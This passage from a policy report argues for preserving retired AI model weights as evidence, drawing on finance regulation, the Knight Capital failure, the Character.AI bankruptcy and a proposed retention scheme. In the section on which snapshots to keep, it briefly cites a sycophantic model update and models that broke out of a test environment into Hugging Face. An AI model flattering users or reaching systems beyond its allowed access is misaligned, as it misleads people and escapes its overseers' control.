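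By contrast, Canada's financial regulator, OSFI, will expect banks and insurers from 1 May 2027 to keep "the retired model and documentation for a set period as a benchmark or fallback". *Guideline E-23* (2025) covers AI models and calls for firms to record each model's version, the date it went into service and the other systems it depended on. Firms should also work out what else they need to do when they retire a model that another company supplied.

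This is the clearest expectation in these financial rules that a company should keep the old model. A bank that followed it would probably still have the model to test if a rejected applicant sued. But the guideline is meant to help the bank manage its own risks, so it gives the applicant no access. It also lets each bank choose how long to keep the model, and that period could end before the applicant finds a lawyer.

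### The fight over trading firms' source code

In late 2015, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures and other derivatives in the US, voted unanimously to propose Regulation Automated Trading, or Regulation AT. The rule would have required certain automated trading firms to keep all their source code, the human-readable instructions that make up a program, in a repository and open it to inspection. The repository would also have included a record of who made each material change, when and why.

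The difficulty was access to source code. The proposal treated the code like a firm's ordinary books and records, so any representative of the CFTC or the Department of Justice could have inspected it on request, according to National Law Review's *CFTC Issues Sweeping Proposed Rulemaking Regarding Automated Trading*. Before the proposal, the CFTC could obtain code in fewer situations, and firms could often negotiate how it would receive and hold the code, as WilmerHale's *CFTC Proposes Regulations for Automated Trading* (2015) explains.

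The CFTC had good reason to want the code, since it might need to find out why an algorithm had gone wrong. Markets Media's *The CFTC's Source Code Dilemma* (2016) called the request understandable but predicted "complete open warfare" with Wall Street if the CFTC insisted. WatersTechnology's *CFTC Chief Counsel Petal Walker Discusses Reg AT's Source Code Proposal* estimated that 90% to 95% of the regulation had at least a fair amount of support, while the source-code provision met universal criticism.

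Firms objected that source code was their most valuable property and not comparable to an accounting ledger. A competitor who saw the code could copy a firm's strategy or trade against it. Firms feared that hackers might steal the code from government computers, or that CFTC staff might take their knowledge of it to a rival. They also wanted to keep the requirement for a subpoena, a formal legal demand that the recipient can challenge before handing anything over.

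The CFTC received 54 comment letters, held a public meeting in June 2016 and received 19 more. It then published a revised proposal, CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading* (2016), which made several concessions:

- Staff could obtain code only by subpoena or through a "special call", which the commissioners themselves would have to approve.
- The rule stated explicitly that the code came under federal confidentiality law. The CFTC pointed out that officials who disclosed trade secrets could go to prison.
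- Firms would keep change records and activity logs only if they already produced them in the ordinary course of business.
- Firms that used other companies' software could rely on the supplier's certificate for some requirements, after checking that it was accurate.

The CFTC added the logs because some commenters argued that code alone was not enough to review a firm's trading. It also asked firms where they stored the settings that affected their systems, since an examiner with only the code might not know how the firm had configured it.

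The revision did not satisfy the critics, because the CFTC could still demand code through a special call, without a subpoena. Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo voted against the revision, arguing that the subpoena process protects property owners from the government. The revised rule also made trading firms responsible for producing their software suppliers' code if the CFTC demanded it, although most suppliers didn't show their code to customers. One industry group had warned that suppliers might stop serving these firms rather than disclose their code.

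In June 2020 the CFTC voted three to two to abandon both versions of Regulation Automated Trading. *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020) says the agency decided not to require firms to hand over source code without a subpoena. Commissioner Brian Quintenz called the earlier plan a "significant, and likely unconstitutional, overreach". The chairman, Heath Tarbert, also objected to the regulation's detailed list of risk controls, which he thought would have tied the law to the technology of 2015.

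Of the two dissenters, Rostin Behnam argued that dislike of a few provisions was no reason to drop the whole proposal, and Dan Berkovitz conceded that parts of it "may have been a bridge too far" but thought the rest was worth revisiting. The CFTC instead adopted three general principles later that year. Exchanges must have rules to prevent, detect and limit disruptions from electronic trading, apply risk controls to all electronic orders, and tell the CFTC about significant disruptions. None of these principles requires a trading firm to keep old code.

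### Would a demand for model weights meet the same objections?

AI developers could make many of the same arguments. A leading model's weights are among its developer's most valuable secrets, and a government office that collected copies from several developers would be an obvious target for thieves. Stolen weights may also be more dangerous than stolen trading code, which has little use without market data and a connection to an exchange.

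An investigator can examine a model without reading or copying its weights. An examiner normally learns how trading code works by reading it, which reveals the firm's strategy. A language model can instead be questioned on an isolated machine kept in the developer's building. Trading Technologies, a software supplier, similarly told the CFTC that tests should focus on what a system does rather than on its source code. Examining models without access to their weights weakens the secrecy objection to preserving them, provided the examiner can verify which model is answering.

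Regulation AT was also meant for routine supervision, and would have let the CFTC ask for code even if nothing had gone wrong. But a family suing over a death, or a regulator investigating a reported incident, has a specific reason to examine a particular model snapshot. A judge can decide whether that reason is good enough and restrict who sees the results.

The CFTC's proposed Regulation AT would have required firms to keep their source code and let officials inspect it without a subpoena. When the CFTC dropped its demand for access without a subpoena, the duty to keep the code disappeared as well. Some firms had opposed that duty too, so a rule limited to storage would still have had critics, but the proposal's failure is stronger evidence against giving officials open access than against requiring storage. The CFTC can still subpoena source code, but it can't obtain a version the firm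 has already deleted. Lawmakers could require AI developers to store weights and leave access to the courts and existing investigative powers.

If a law made the bank responsible for producing the old snapshot of the OpenAI model used in its loan system, the bank would be as dependent on OpenAI as trading firms were on their software suppliers. Putting the duty on the developer instead would avoid this problem.

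### How old code cost Knight Capital $460 million

Knight Capital was a large US trading firm. In summer 2012 it was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. This meant changing its order router, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) gives the sequence:

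1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left the code on the router's servers.
2. In 2005 it moved the part of the program that counted how many shares the router had already traded. It didn't test whether Power Peg still worked afterwards.
3. In late July 2012 Knight installed the new code, which reused a software switch that had once turned on Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers.
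4. On 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the switch started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it could no longer tell when it had traded enough shares.
5. While looking for the fault, staff removed the new code from the seven working servers. This started Power Peg on those servers as well.

No second technician had checked the installation, according to Feldman's summary of the case, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*. Before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails about an error involving Power Peg, but nobody acted on them. In about 45 minutes, the router made more than 4 million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Knight lost over $460 million. It later paid a $12 million penalty for lacking adequate safeguards, according to the SEC (2013).

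Power Peg still existed because Knight had failed to remove the code from servers that were still trading, not because Knight had kept it for investigators. Retired software should be stored away from live systems, but this doesn't require destroying every copy. An AI developer should copy a retired model to a separate archive, check the copy, and then delete the model from the servers that handle users' requests. Otherwise a routing mistake could send users to a chatbot the company had withdrawn because it was dangerous.

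The same separation is necessary when somebody restores the model for an examiner. RTS 6 already requires firms to test trading algorithms in an environment separate from live trading, and FINRA recommends the same for significant tests.

Canada's guideline allows retired models to be used as fallbacks, but Knight's attempted repair also shows the risk of doing so. Staff returned seven servers to an earlier version that had worked the day before, but incoming orders now used the old switch in a new way. A bank that keeps an old model as a fallback should regularly test it with its current systems. It should also keep a separate, unchanged copy for investigators, because updating the fallback would alter the evidence.

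The case also shows the limits of keeping only orders and messages. Records of 4 million trades could show what the router did, but not why it did it. To explain the failure, the SEC had to trace software changes back to 2003, nine years before the incident, which is longer than any fixed retention period in the trading rules.

### How the three sectors compare

The medical device, aviation and finance industries have long preserved evidence, but none has a general rule requiring companies to keep retired systems ready to run. The closest precedents are the archive of released software under the medical standard IEC 62304, FINRA's advice on old code and Canada's guideline on retired models. The table covers the main trading rules but not the separate guidance for banks.

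| | Medical devices | Aviation | Financial trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object kept | Design, production and complaint records, and released software under IEC 62304 | Flight data and cockpit audio, plus wreckage and documents after an accident | Orders, trades, business messages and records of system changes |
| Period | The device's lifetime and at least 2 years from release in the US; 10 years after the last sale in the EU, or 15 for implants | The last 25 hours of flight data and 2 or 25 hours of audio; after an accident, until the NTSB takes or releases the evidence | Mostly 3 or 6 years in the US and 5 in the EU |
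| Trigger | Each product or software release, with an extra file for each serious event | Recording is continuous; an accident or reportable incident triggers the wider duty | Each order, trade, message or system change |
| Custodian | The manufacturer | The aircraft's operator, then the NTSB | The trading firm or exchange, sometimes through a storage company |
| Who may see it | Regulators, and patients through a regulator or court | The NTSB, with limited access for the public and the courts | Financial regulators, and opponents in a lawsuit through the courts |
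| Must the system remain runnable? | No fixed duty, though IEC 62304 requires an archived copy | No, but similar aircraft are usually still flying | No, though FINRA suggests archiving old code |

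## Who should keep retired models, for how long and on what terms?

Lawmakers would have to decide who stores a retired AI model, how quickly it must run again and who may question it, because they can't simply copy a rule from medicine, aviation or finance. The table sets out six options, starting with the least demanding. The costs are for the trillion-parameter model priced earlier and exclude staff time.

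| Option | What it can prove | Cost | Exposure to theft | Independence from the developer | If the developer fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preservation only after a legal claim | Whatever the model can show, if it still exists | Nothing before a claim, then $71 a year | Low | None | Depends on the court and any buyer |
| Storage by the developer, with a registered fingerprint | That the file is unchanged and, with regular proofs, still there | $71 a year | Low if offline | Outsiders can check the file but not use it | Depends on the court and any buyer |
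| Duty to restore the model within a set number of days | How the model responds to new questions | $71 a year, $2,300 per rehearsal and $3,800 per 40-hour examination | Higher during an examination | An authority decides when, but the developer runs the model | Perhaps nobody can restore it |
| Constant access for approved auditors | The same, including faults nobody has reported | $837,000 a year | High | Auditors choose the questions, but the developer runs the model | Access ends when the money does |
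| Independent or government escrow | The same, if the custodian can run the model | $71 a year plus the custodian's fees | One more site to protect | High | The copy survives if the fees are prepaid |
| Public release of the weights | Anyone can test the model | Little for the developer | Complete | Complete | The copies survive |

Only the fingerprint helps show that a preserved file is the one people used, so every other option needs it too. A common format would make registration easier. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes one that covers training data, weights, compressed versions and individual answers, and links each answer to a model version. It is one person's draft, submitted to the body that sets internet standards, and was due to expire on 2 October.

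Constant access would mainly help auditors looking for unknown problems. Anthropic is exploring whether to keep selected models available to the public after retirement as the cost and complexity fall.

Public release preserves a model best, but nobody can reverse it. It makes most sense when equally capable models are already free to download.

### Escrow or proof of retention?

Siddiqui argues for "evidentiary model escrow" in *The Retiring Witness*, which contains the census of model retirements. The argument starts from the gap between how long models stay in service and how long people may need to examine the models' decisions.

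In their joint paper, Ku and Siddiqui accept published weights as an alternative to escrow, since these would also let people run the old model. They want a company that claims to have a model in escrow to describe the arrangement and its limits, because the word "escrow" alone doesn't show that anyone can run the model.

Some supporters of preservation reply that proof of retention is safer than escrow, because the developer never makes a copy for anyone else. Instead, it proves at intervals that it still holds the registered file. Each proof also adds to a public record, so the developer's promise becomes easier to believe over time.

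Another copy does mean another place to protect, although encryption reduces the risk. But proof of retention can only reveal a loss, not repair it. A developer could pass a check, then stop paying for storage and lose the model before the next check.

Proof of retention therefore suits a large developer that is likely to survive and is not in a dispute over the model. Escrow is worth the extra risk when the developer may fail or when people accuse it of hiding evidence.

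The custodian could be a government office or a private firm. A government office is less likely to go bankrupt, but it would attract spies, and the government may be suing the developer. Trading firms' resistance to handing over source code suggests that AI developers would fight government custody. They would accept a private custodian more easily, but it could go bankrupt, and it might lack the hardware to run a model built for a developer's own systems.

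In either case, the developer has to deposit the model. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) argues that audit evidence lasts only if it is held by whoever controls changes to the model. A bank that audits an OpenAI model can't stop OpenAI from changing it, so the bank's results go out of date. Only OpenAI knows when it has replaced the weights, so only OpenAI can deposit each version in time.

### Preservation for history and research

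Tim Johnson and Nick Obradovich approached the problem from a different direction in a 2024 article on retiring AI systems in ways that serve history and research. vale.rocks' *AI Model History is Being Lost*, an essay on the same subject, describes four of their proposals:

- The law should not penalise developers for keeping outdated models available.
- Developers could run an old model on request, with the user paying.
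- A public body or another third party could host old models for everyone and save money through scale.
- Developers could publish the weights.

The essay calls the first two reasonable but unrealistic. Developers have little incentive to revive models that might embarrass them, and could refuse a journalist planning an exposé. Charging users would also limit access to people who can pay. According to vale.rocks, demand probably wouldn't support a shared host, and publishing the models would be the best way to preserve them, but companies have no apparent reason to agree to it. Old models may still contain techniques that competitors could use, and many are too large for home computers.

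These objections are weaker when models are kept for investigations. A court can order a reluctant developer to cooperate, and the price of a 40-hour examination is modest for a lawsuit over a death. A shared host would need far fewer accelerators if it ran models only for approved examiners.

The proposal on penalties would be useful in a narrower form. A developer might fear that reviving a model with weak safeguards would break newer safety rules. Lawmakers could specify that running it on an isolated machine for an approved examiner doesn't count as offering it to the public.

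### The case against a general duty

Opponents of a general duty to keep retired models can point out that few investigations need them. Conversations and company records settle many disputes, and running the program produced the central finding in only one of the four historical cases described earlier.

Suppose that only one stored model in a hundred ever helps an investigation. Storing all hundred for ten years would cost about $71,000, a small sum if that investigation concerns a death or thousands of refused loans. Keeping all hundred constantly available would cost about $837 million. Such a low rate of use would justify rejecting a duty of constant access, but not a duty of storage.

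A litigation hold has the advantage of applying only where there is a real dispute, but it comes too late for people who discover the harm after the developer has deleted the model. Opponents can also argue that holds already protect the models that matter, but we can't count the cases people never brought because the model was gone. Many other cases settle before anybody tests the software, so the public record probably understates how often a model would have been useful.

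The burden on small developers is a more serious objection. Disks are cheap for them too, but they would have to keep careful records, secure the archive and rehearse restoring the model. A start-up that adapts someone else's model could reasonably keep only its own adapter, prompts and settings, while the original developer keeps the base model. Lawmakers could exempt firms with few users whose products don't affect decisions such as credit, hiring or medical care.

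An exemption based on revenue would be a mistake, because a struggling company can have millions of users and is more likely to disappear than a large one.

Any duty to keep retired models also needs a safety exception. *Model weight preservation*, an essay on Anthropic's promise, describes Haggstrom's worry about keeping dangerous models as fairly compelling and argues that a promise with safety conditions would be more credible than an absolute one. A regulator could allow early deletion when no form of storage is safe enough.

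### What happened to Character.AI's models

Character.AI, a service whose chatbots play characters, friends and romantic partners, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. It had settled several lawsuits over teenagers' suicides and self-harm earlier that year, according to Harrison Dupré's *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (2026). The best-known suit, which Megan Garcia brought after her 14-year-old son died, was formally dismissed in October. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that state investigations and other private lawsuits continue.

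At first it was unclear whether anyone would take over Character.ai's models. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers*, reports that the company's banker said litigation and regulatory problems had put buyers off. Disney offered $20 million, but only for some legal claims and a licence to use some of the technology. The litigants and regulators, who had the most reason to preserve the models as evidence, had therefore made the company harder to sell.

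Character.AI named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as opening bidder for the rest of the business when the LLC was one day old. The judge made the company reveal that an investment firm, Octave Advisors, was behind it. Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid worth over $32 million, and *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) lists "AI models" among the assets it will receive. The court will consider the sale on 7 and 8 December, and Character.AI expects to complete it around 31 December.

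The public documents deal with privacy far more than with evidence. In October, 39 states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for anyone who acquired Character.AI's platform and its users' data. The standard sale contract that the company filed in November contained none of them and transferred the assets "as is", according to *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026). No publicly known term would require the buyer to keep old model snapshots, record their fingerprints or let claimants test them, though the final order could still add one.

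The company is also selling its assets "free and clear" of claims as far as the law allows, according to the court notice in its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Such a sale generally protects the buyer from the seller's debts. It doesn't permit anyone to destroy evidence, but a buyer that isn't being sued may have no duty to keep an old model until it receives a subpoena. The bankrupt company remains the defendant but no longer controls the model.

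The states' privacy demands could conflict with preservation. On 20 November, the states asked the judge to exclude certain sensitive data and the models trained on it from the sale, citing the FTC's earlier destruction orders. Jones (2026) argues in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* that the court should pause the sale until it knows how the company built its models. It is still unknown whether the company trained them on the chats of Garcia's son.

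Character.AI told the proposed buyer that it had records of where each model's training data came from. Those records, and perhaps the models, could help show what the company did with children's data. Destroying them now would protect the children's privacy but lose that evidence. The court could instead seal one copy of each model as evidence.

The accounts of users under 18 raise a similar problem. They will not go to Smirks and Pangs. This protects the children's privacy, but their conversations are the most direct evidence in any lawsuit over harm to a child. Somebody has to keep the relevant conversations after the company has sold its business and its staff have left.

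The court has appointed an independent privacy ombudsman. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026) reports that, according to North Carolina's attorney general, the ombudsman's review covers AI-related assets as well as user data. But nobody has a comparable job protecting evidence. Character.AI published the sale notice on 5 November and objections were due on 18 November, so an injured user who relied on the notice had 13 days to find a lawyer and ask for a model to be kept.

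The judge could fill this gap by listing the snapshots in the sale order and requiring the buyer to keep them, with their serving stacks, for a fixed period. A promise in the sale contract might be weaker. For example, the November deal's promises about users' privacy ended when the sale closed (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*).

### How software escrow deals with bankruptcy

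Businesses that depend on a supplier's software have long used escrow to protect themselves. The supplier deposits its source code with an agent, who releases it to the customer if the supplier stops maintaining the software or goes out of business. For a fee, agents also verify the deposit, with checks that range from reading the list of files to building and running the program.

Some escrow agents now offer escrow for AI. Codekeeper's *What is AI escrow?* lists weights, prompts, training data and deployment settings among the things a company can deposit. These are close to what an investigator needs, although the service is meant to keep customers' automated systems running.

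Bankruptcy complicates release from escrow. US law often blocks contract terms triggered only by a bankruptcy filing, so lawyers usually add practical triggers, such as a failure to provide support. If the bankrupt supplier abandons a software licence, section 365(n) of the Bankruptcy Code lets the customer keep its rights to the software as it stood when the case began, including its rights under a linked escrow agreement. The customer must continue to pay any royalties due.

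Software escrow protects customers who hold a licence, but a family suing over a chatbot has no licence to the weights and no contract with the escrow agent. An escrow scheme for evidence would therefore need a law or court order that names a regulator or court as the beneficiary. The law or order should also bind anyone who buys the developer, or the new owner of the weights might demand the deposit back. The developer should pay the agent's fees in advance, because it may stop paying if it goes bankrupt.

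### How long to keep a model

The retention period should depend on how long people have to bring a claim, which is usually much longer than a model stays in service. For example, a model launched on 1 March 2027 and retired on 30 June 2028 would have been in service for 16 months, close to the median in Siddiqui's census.

| Possible claim | Usual time limit | Last date for this model |
|---|---|---|
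| Credit discrimination under US federal law | 5 years from the decision | June 2033 |
| Injury to a 13-year-old in California | The 20th birthday, because the two-year limit starts at 18 | June 2035 |
| Injury by a defective product in the EU | 3 years from discovery, and normally no more than 10 from launch | March 2037 |

A reasonable rule would be to keep each model for ten years after launch or seven years after its last use, whichever is later. The seven years would keep the model available until a 13-year-old who used it on its last day turned 20. For most models the ten-year period would apply, but the longest-lived model in the census, which was in service for about 40 months, would be kept about four months longer.

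Keeping models for ten years would still fail some people. Users of the Post Office's Capture software came forward almost 25 years after it was replaced, and the EU allows up to 25 years for claims over injuries that are slow to appear. But a longer period for all models would be harder to justify for those whose weights contain personal data. *Algorithms that remember* points out that the legal limit on how long companies may store such data could require them to discard models as well as training data. It would be better to review each model at the end of its period and extend storage only for a stated reason.

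### Which snapshots to keep

The duty to preserve models should cover every set of weights that answered outside users, even briefly. A minimum period of service would exclude the "sycophantic" GPT-4o update, which OpenAI soon withdrew but which investigators might want more than versions that ran for a year. The duty should also cover internal models that can act on outside systems, since OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face from a test environment.

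Developers create many other versions during training, and keeping them all would cost more and reveal more secrets. Of these, they could keep only the base model and any teacher model whose outputs they used for training.

Keeping only one snapshot from each product line may leave investigators without the evidence they need. *Auditing a Moving Target* distinguishes flaws found in one model from biases that a whole class of models shares, for instance because developers trained them on similar data. A later snapshot might reveal a shared bias, but not a flaw that disappeared in an update, and nobody knows in advance which kind a future case will involve.

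Developers should archive each snapshot when it enters service. Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that a provider may silently update or retire a model between an incident and the investigation. An order to save "the current model" could then preserve the replacement instead of the model involved in the incident.

### What should freeze deletion

Even with a fixed retention period, some events should stop a developer from deleting a model or the related logs:

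- a lawyer's letter or formal complaint that identifies the product and the approximate dates
- a report of a serious incident to an authority
- a request from a court or regulator
- the developer's bankruptcy, or the sale of its business.

The freeze should begin automatically, as the duty to preserve wreckage does after an aircraft accident. Otherwise the developer, which has an interest in the outcome, would decide whether a complaint was serious enough to justify a freeze. The freeze should last until the authority releases the evidence or the last related case ends.

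Some people might file complaints just to cause trouble. The burden on the developer would be small if a complaint only barred it from deleting an archived model and the disputed conversations, but only a judge should be able to order a developer to stop deleting all users' conversations.

### Who may query the model

Regulators and court-appointed experts should be able to use a restored model when they have a specific question about it. Accredited auditors, researchers and journalists could apply to an independent panel, so that the developer couldn't refuse them just because the findings might be embarrassing. The panel would consider whether applicants need the old model to answer their question and can handle it safely.

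The precautions should depend on the type of access. A matrix published by the British defence and security think tank RUSI (2026) lists the risks of giving outsiders access to advanced models, their severity and possible controls, though RUSI describes it as incomplete. For most questions, an examiner could send prompts to an isolated machine and take away only the answers. Reading the model's internal activity would require a stronger reason and closer supervision.

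Examiners would have to keep trade secrets and other users' conversations confidential. The developer shouldn't see an opponent's prompts until the tests are over, but it should then receive the full results so its own expert can check them. If an examiner finds a dangerous flaw that also affects current models, the developer could ask for up to 90 days to fix it before publication. The developer should have no right to block publication altogether.

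The developer would pay for storage and rehearsals, and the person requesting an examination would normally pay for the accelerators. A judge could make the developer pay for them if the claimant couldn't afford to.

### One model from launch to year ten

The example below applies these choices to the model launched in March 2027. The developer, lawsuit and bankruptcy are invented, and lawmakers could reasonably choose different retention periods.

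The developer keeps two encrypted copies of the model and an independent custodian keeps a third. The developer, the custodian, an auditor, a regulator and a court-approved trustee each hold one part of the key. Any three of the five can unlock the model, but only for an approved examination or rehearsal. The developer pays the custodian for ten years in advance, and this payment covers rehearsals if the developer fails.

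| Date | What happens | Level of preservation |
|---|---|---|
| March 2027 | The developer registers fingerprints of the weights and serving stack. An auditor checks them against the live service and saves repeated answers to secret prompts. | Queryable by the public |
| March 2027 to June 2028 | The developer logs every change to prompts and filters, and archives each new snapshot separately. It proves every three months that it still has the files. | Queryable by the public |
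| July 2028 | The developer checks the archive, then removes the retired model from its live servers. | Restorable within 30 days |
| July 2028 to June 2029 | Approved examiners can use the model for one week each quarter. | Queryable for four weeks, otherwise restorable |
| February 2030 | A family's lawyer writes about a death in May 2028. The letter freezes the user's logs and stops any deletion of the model. | Restorable within 30 days |
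| October 2030 | A court's expert spends 40 hours replaying the conversation with the original system prompt and a more cautious one. | Queryable by the expert |
| 2032 | The developer goes bankrupt. The buyer must honour the scheme, and the custodian takes over the yearly rehearsals. | Restorable within 30 days |
| July 2033 | The limit for US credit claims has passed, so rehearsals end. | Stored |
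| 2034 | The family's case ends, and the court lifts the freeze. | Stored |
| December 2036 | The custodian announces the planned deletion and invites objections. | Stored |
| March 2037 | Nobody has objected. The custodian and the buyer delete their copies and certify this, but keep the fingerprints and test results. | Deleted |

At the prices used earlier, ten years of storage would cost about $700, the four weeks of general access $64,000, four yearly rehearsals $9,200 and the expert's examination $3,800. The total is about $78,000, plus staff, auditing and the custodian's fees. Without general access, the total before those additional costs would be under $14,000, so a smaller developer could reasonably skip it.

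The bankruptcy is the hardest case for this scheme. The custodian would still have the files, but might have to restore the model without the developer's engineers, using only the written instructions from earlier rehearsals.
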